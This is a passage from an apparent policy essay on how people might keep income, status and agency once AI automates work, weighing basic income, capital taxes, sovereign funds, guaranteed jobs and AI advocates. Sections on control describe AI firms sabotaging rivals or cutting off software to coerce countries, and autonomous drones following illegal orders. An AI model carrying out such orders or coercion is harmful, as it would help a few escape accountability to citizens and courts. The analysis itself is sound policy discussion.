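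Competition would force people to enhance themselves only if a human still had to do the task, enhancement helped, and rivals were free to use it. University exams and the remaining professional jobs might meet all three conditions for a while. But once AI does the whole job, enhancement no longer keeps people competitive. If a machine makes a decision in one second and a person takes ten minutes, a person enhanced to work twice as fast still takes 300 times as long as the machine. In contests that people reserve for humans, such as chess or athletics, organisers can ban enhancement, though such bans are hard to enforce, as drug testing in sport shows.

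Supervising AI could be an exception. If only people with implants could follow what the most advanced systems were doing, everyone else would have to trust those people. Voters already depend on experts they can't check, but they can usually find another expert who disagrees. That would be harder if everyone with implants belonged to one company or class.

It is possible to benefit from AI without changing yourself, but refusing every implant may not be enough to ensure that. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* warns that the AI agents that find people bargains and opportunities could also shape their choices until they are less able to decide on their own purposes.

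### What earns respect?

People can do meaningful work and compete for status, or do neither. Work is one of the main ways people gain status, and a surgeon can care about her patients and also want to run the department. Someone who looks after her father, or plays the piano alone, is neither working for pay nor trying to outrank anyone.

Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, who lost their work and their rank together. They included some of the world's best swordsmen, but after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Their position in society and their traditions soon disappeared. Their skill had been part of what gave them status, so they hadn't chosen between meaningful skill and status.

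In *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, Bruenig (2026) observes that certain intellectual skills now earn the highest incomes and that society regards the resulting inequality as justified. He thinks AI may undermine this belief. If a machine can do a lawyer's reasoning for a few cents, it becomes harder to see why people who reason well deserve to be rich. That might be good for those who never had such skills, but society would then respect something else, which could be worse.

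One possible basis for status is family history. In the essay that Alexander's earlier piece replies to, Laine predicts that important people will owe their position to something they or their relatives did before AGI, as in "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". Human ambition would be limited to social and political games among people who know each other. Ancestry is a worse basis for respect than cleverness in at least one way, because people can't improve theirs by studying.

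Alexander is more cheerful, and thinks people alive today could earn lasting respect without wealth. His example is Saint Veronica, who handed Jesus a cloth on the way to his crucifixion. Artists have painted her for centuries, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year is forgotten. If humanity spreads across the galaxy, Alexander expects enormous numbers of historians to study the generation that built AI, so even small good deeds could become famous. In 2014 he suggested that everyone would be famous to fifteen people. For the eight billion people now alive, that would take 120 billion future admirers if each admired only one person.

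The Gospels don't mention Veronica, so she may never have existed. Fame after death also wouldn't improve the accountant's standing among her neighbours, or help people born after the period that interested the historians. But the example shows that people admire kindness as well as ability, and a machine that is better at accounting doesn't make anyone less kind.

Alexander also lists living people with very different kinds of status, including Jeff Bezos, Bernie Sanders, the education activist Malala Yousafzai, Dolly Parton and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River. Most of them became famous through their work or by helping others. If autopilots never failed, nobody could earn status the way Sullenberger did. People may still respect courage and usefulness, but they will have fewer chances to show either.

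### More than two classes

If income, status and agency can each be high or low, there are eight possible combinations. The idea of an elite and an underclass includes only two of them, the one where all three are high and the one where all three are low.

| Income | Status | Agency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The founder of a leading AI company in 2026 |
| High | High | Low | An admired chief executive in Borretti's future, where AI makes the decisions |
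| High | Low | High | Jay Gould, a railroad owner and one of the most hated men in nineteenth-century America |
| High | Low | Low | A rich Osaka merchant around 1700 |
| Low | High | High | Mohandas Gandhi during India's independence movement |
| Low | High | Low | A low-ranking samurai around 1800 |
| Low | Low | High | A landless citizen of democratic Athens |
| Low | Low | Low | A medieval serf |

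Merchants and samurai in Japan lived in the same towns but had almost opposite problems. The official order ranked merchants below samurai, farmers and artisans, and gave them no part in government, however rich they were. A low-ranking samurai had the privilege of wearing two swords, but he lived on a small stipend, was often in debt to merchants, and needed his lord's permission to marry or leave the domain. The accountant is like the merchant if her neighbours look down on her, and like Borretti's executive if they respect her.

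Some of these combinations are probably less stable than others. The Yodoya were rich only until the government took their wealth, and the accountant's income is insecure for the same reason. Poor Athenians' power was harder to take away, because they rowed the ships of the navy that protected the city. Even a fifth-century BC critic of the democracy admitted that this entitled them to a larger say. Citizens whose work wasn't needed would have no such claim, so the Athenian example doesn't show that poor people would keep their power after full automation.

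The table also leaves out the middle, where most people in rich democracies are today, and it treats personal and political agency as one thing. Gandhi had great political influence over his country's future but little personal freedom during the years the British imprisoned him.

### Where the choice is real

Control over force is harder to divide than income or shares, since a country can pay every citizen the same dividend but can't give each of them part of the army to command. Krier accepts that the state must have the final say over force, because someone has to enforce the agents' contracts. He also wants the state to forbid uses of technology that could let one person threaten civilisation. If the most capable AI made such uses possible, someone would have to decide who could use it, even in his decentralised future.

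Control over the best AI might also be hard to share because whoever has it may be able to sabotage rivals' systems or buy up the chips they need, so that nobody else could catch up. The owner of the second-best factory, by contrast, can still sell useful goods. Carvalho warns that a few AI companies could punish a whole country by cutting off software it depends on, which he compares to a national strike. Trammell and Patel also expect highly concentrated ownership of capital to bring concentrated political and military power. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that AI could produce states that don't answer to their citizens and are more stable than any earlier dictatorship.

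Every state already has a few people who command and many who don't. In a democracy the many can remove the few, so they share control over the army without commanding any of it. "Join the elite or be left behind" would accurately describe a society where the many had lost that ability. Whether someone was an insider or an outsider would matter more there than any difference in income.

"Join the elite" would still be poor advice for most people. If 1,000 people controlled the army and the best AI in a country of ten million, only one person in 10,000 could be an insider. Working for an AI company probably wouldn't be enough, because such companies have thousands of employees and few of them make the important decisions. Alexander notes that founding an ordinary business software company wouldn't get anyone in either. One person's efforts are also unlikely to determine whether power stays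 accountable, but if it does, the other 9,999 benefit too.

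## What could protect people's income, status and agency?

Most proposals for life after transformative AI would replace lost income. Few would do much for status, and the ones that aim to protect agency mostly lack detail. These are separate problems. A government could, for example, double someone's monthly payment without giving them any more say over whether it continues.

### Paying everyone

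A universal basic income is a regular payment to every person, whether or not they work. Some AI executives support versions of it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Elon Musk has called for "universal HIGH INCOME" checks from the federal government, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

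Giving 340 million Americans $2,000 a month each would cost about $8.2 trillion a year today, more than the whole federal budget and roughly a quarter of national output. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would take less than 3% of it. But anyone living on that payment alone would then be much further below the average income, so the payment would have to rise with the economy to protect their relative position.

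Equal payments to everyone don't narrow the income gap in dollars. If one person has $10,000 a year, another has $1 million and both receive $24,000, their incomes are still $990,000 apart. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that the effect on inequality depends on who pays for the program.

A basic income probably wouldn't slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which a firm that replaces a worker saves the wage, while the worker's lost spending hurts every firm a little. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. A basic income makes displaced workers better off but doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate, because people receive it whether or not a machine has taken their job.

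### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Countries would have to levy it together, because owners could otherwise easily invest elsewhere. A factory today needs skilled workers nearby, but a robot factory could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters.

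Fast growth would let investors escape a tax more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. If she sends all her new investment to the other, she will have twice as much there as in the first after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. A country that stayed out of the agreement might attract enough capital to outgrow the rest of the world, which would then struggle to punish it.

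Albrecht replies that owners could escape even a worldwide tax by spending their money instead of saving it. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If governments take half of all returns, investments have to earn 8% before tax, so people stop building machines that would have earned 5% or 6%. Workers with fewer machines produce less, and their wages fall. Workers could therefore bear much of a tax aimed at owners.

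This is a serious objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still live on wages. It is weaker under full automation, when people would have little in wages to lose and live mainly on what the tax funded. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think it would be worth it for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Albrecht's calculation also applies one rate to all owners. If the tax applied only to the largest fortunes, small savers could finance some of the machines that billionaires no longer did.

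Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially, and perhaps add money to small ones. People seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about what they can spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must.

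### What the models of 2026 recommend

The best tax may change as automation advances. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely mainly on consumption taxes at first, when machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. With a 25% tax on spending, $1 million in savings buys only $800,000 worth of goods, whether the owner spends it now or in twenty years. The tax therefore works like a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth and doesn't penalise saving.

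Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources to expand, and a consumption tax wouldn't cover that. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting, since whatever people take now can't keep growing. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at around 4%.

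*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* puts more weight on who owns the hardware. In its model, software's share of income eventually shrinks because software is easy to copy, while chips and robots stay scarce. At that point, a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, would do little to reduce inequality. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends such taxes, but only for the earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers.

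The two policies that do best in the comparison are a basic income funded by capital taxes and "universal basic capital", which gives each person a share of the capital itself. They could produce similar incomes, but a tax leaves a few people owning the machines, and those owners have reasons to hide income abroad and lobby for smaller payments. By design, the model includes little about how people would change their saving, so it can't be used to answer Albrecht's objection.

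If AI replaces only some workers, the government may have to tax other workers to compensate those it replaces. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that when one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to cover the losses, so the government also has to tax people such as AI engineers, whose pay rises fastest.

In one model with competing AI companies, the tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old living standard first rises and then falls as the economy grows. But the rate needed to give them an equal share of the gains keeps rising.

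### Owning a share

A public fund could collect capital income without taxing it every year. If output is $200,000 a person and capital earns 80% of it, capital income is $160,000 a person. A fund that owned a fifth of all capital could pay everyone $32,000 a year. In the United States today, where output is about $90,000 a person and capital earns roughly 40%, a fund with the same share would pay only about $7,000 a year. If a fund paid out all its income while other owners reinvested, its share of the capital would shrink over time.

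Norway and Alaska both save oil money in funds, but they use the returns differently. Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year through the ordinary budget, and the fund pays no dividends to individuals. Alaska's fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 for each resident. The state uses it to help pay for public services, and also paid each eligible resident $1,000 that year.

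Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would create a much larger fund through a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the biggest American AI companies. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would give every American just over $1,000. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, though, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise that money. About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported the share transfer, according to Fortune (2026).

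Chen (2026) reported in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* that senior Trump administration officials were looking at taking stakes in AI companies and sharing the proceeds with the public. OpenAI offered the government between 1% and 5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion would be worth $75 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $11.

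Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with a large stake would have a reason never to let those companies fail.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Norway's and Alaska's, partly because those governments already had rights to the oil, whereas private investors paid to build the AI companies. Sanders answers that AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a claim on it too.

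A fund could also affect agency, depending on who votes its shares. Norway's fund generally can't own more than 10% of a company's voting shares. Sanders's would own half, and a seven-member commission could block companies' decisions. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. Voters could therefore influence the commission through elections, which they can't do with Anthropic's founders, but seven people would still have enormous power, as the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes.

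Governments can also give people capital. In July 2025 Congress created investment accounts for American children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 through 2028. At a 7% annual return, that would grow to about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on, but such accounts could hold much larger sums. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate these holdings.

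### Can policy protect status?

Guaranteed jobs could give people a recognised place to go, as the trial in Marienthal suggests. They are easiest to justify while some useful work remains. India has promised rural households paid manual work since 2005. In December 2025 its parliament raised the promise from 100 days a year to 125 and made most states pay more of the cost.

After full automation, many guaranteed jobs would consist of tasks that machines could do better. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Juelfs, which found that making payments conditional on work is worthwhile only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account. That seems possible, since someone might turn down a job without realising how much she would enjoy having colleagues. But if her neighbours thought the work was pointless, doing it might embarrass her.

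Shorter hours could spread the remaining ordinary jobs among more people. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026). A firm that cuts everyone's week from 40 hours to 32 needs 25% more people to work the same total hours.

Governments could also give more recognition to useful things people do without pay. Germany's pension system credits parents with three years of average contributions for each child born since 1992. In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a "participation income" for people who work, study, care for someone or volunteer. But an official would have to decide what counted and could favor some people over others, as critics say Chinese officials do with the *dibao*. Public honors avoid that problem only if nobody's income depends on them, and they wouldn't raise anyone's rank if everyone received them.

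Frank's progressive consumption tax would make competition for status less expensive. Each household would report its income and savings, and the government would tax the difference, above an allowance, at rates that rise with spending. A family taxed at a top rate of 100% would pay $2 million for a $1 million home extension. Frank expects rich families to build less, which would put less pressure on the families just below them. Anyone who stopped competing would then fall less far behind.

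The tax would work better for some contests than others. In the earlier example of two families and one university place, each family has a reason to hire a tutor as long as it costs less than $25,000, so a tax would have to exceed 150% to end the contest. Families can cut back on floor space more gradually. A tax on seafront flats would mostly lower what bidders offered the seller, and much the same people would get the flats. The tax could save the accountant money, but it would not raise her rank.

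### Access to AI and someone to argue for you

If AI becomes necessary for understanding laws, starting projects or challenging officials, people without it will lose agency even if they have money. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in its April paper that access to AI should be treated as basic to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. Estonia began giving upper secondary students access to AI tools in September 2025. In 2024 Altman suggested going further and giving everyone a share of computing power that they could use, sell or donate.

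Giving people small, equal shares of computing power wouldn't give everyone equal power. Suppose 1,000 owners keep 80% of a country's computing power, and ten million other adults split the remaining 20% equally. Each owner then has 40,000 times as much as each of the other adults. But if the ten million pooled their shares, they would have a quarter as much as all the owners together, which could be enough to run their own research or check the government's claims. If they sold their shares instead, they would gain income but not this ability.

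AI delegates could make people's existing rights easier to use. Kulveit and colleagues suggest delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully. If the accountant's payment stopped by mistake, her delegate could find the relevant rule, file an appeal the same day and look for others with the same problem. She would still need a court that could order the government to pay.

She would also need an advocate that was on her side. The law could require providers to be loyal to their users, much as lawyers must be to clients, and give users the right to switch providers. If one company's model ran everyone's advocates, the company could weaken them all at once, perhaps when users were in a dispute with it.

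### Limits on control

Other protections depend on whether anyone can stop the people who control force and the best AI. Amodei worries that drones would follow illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse. He proposes requiring autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials. This would replace some of the protection Germany had during the Kapp Putsch, when civil servants refused to cooperate with the coup. The proposal would work only if outsiders could check whose orders the weapons actually followed.

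So far, AI laws have mostly addressed other dangers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, which Anthropic supported, requiring the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage safety risks. These laws don't limit how many votes a founder can hold or how much computing power one company can own. Sanders's bill would reduce founders' control but move much of it to his commission.

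Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep political power without being needed for production, if enough of them could cause serious disruption. They compare this to people who no longer do physical work going to the gym for exercise. They want this power to be too weak to "bring the world to its knees", but they don't say what form it should take. Any power to disrupt that could force a government to listen might also help terrorists, so courts and elections seem much safer while they still work.

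### Who could take each protection away?

Alaska shows how easily elected politicians can cut a popular payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend each year. By 2025 it was less than a third of what the formula in state law would have paid. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments to residents.

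Capital in people's own names may be harder to take away, because each owner can object to losing a particular account. But in 2010 Hungary told members of private pension funds to move their savings to the state or lose future state pension rights, and almost all of them moved their savings. A downloaded AI model is even harder to take back, as long as its owner has hardware to run it.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work. That gives people less reason to worry about acting late. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse suggests that waiting would be risky, since people may lose their influence along with their jobs. Both views could be right if votes count for long enough. In that case, governments could introduce a basic income after most jobs had gone, but they would need to limit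 control over armies and AI before then.

A separate reason to start public ownership early is that a fund can buy shares before AI profits raise their price. Korinek and Lockwood also see early ownership as insurance, because the shares would pay little if AI disappointed and a lot if it replaced most workers. An unexpected tax on existing capital, such as Sanders's, can't discourage investments that people have already made, but investors might fear another one and invest less in future.

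Acting early may not be enough, though. A constitution that workers win while they can still strike won't protect them later unless judges, officials and AI systems keep enforcing it.

| Proposal | Income | Status | Agency | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Yes, if it rises with the economy | Little effect | More personal freedom, little political power | A legislative majority |
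| Worldwide capital tax | Yes, by funding payments | Narrows gaps in wealth | Some, by shrinking the largest fortunes | Any major country that leaves the agreement |
| Public fund | Yes | Little effect | Depends on who votes the shares | The government that controls the fund |
| Personal capital accounts | Yes | Some, through ownership | A little independence | A government willing to seize savings |
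| Guaranteed jobs | Yes | Yes, if others respect the work | Little effect | The government that pays |
| Recognition of care and voluntary work | Only if it includes money | Some | Little effect | Officials, though not the respect of neighbours |
| Progressive consumption tax | Can fund payments | Cheaper contests, similar ranks | Little effect | A legislative majority |
| Guaranteed access to AI | Some, if people can sell their share | Little effect | Some, especially if people pool it | Whoever runs the data centers |
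| AI advocates | Help people claim what they are owed | Little effect | Yes, while courts have power | The provider |
| Limits on control of force and AI | Make other protections safer | More equal standing | Yes | Whoever controls enforcement |
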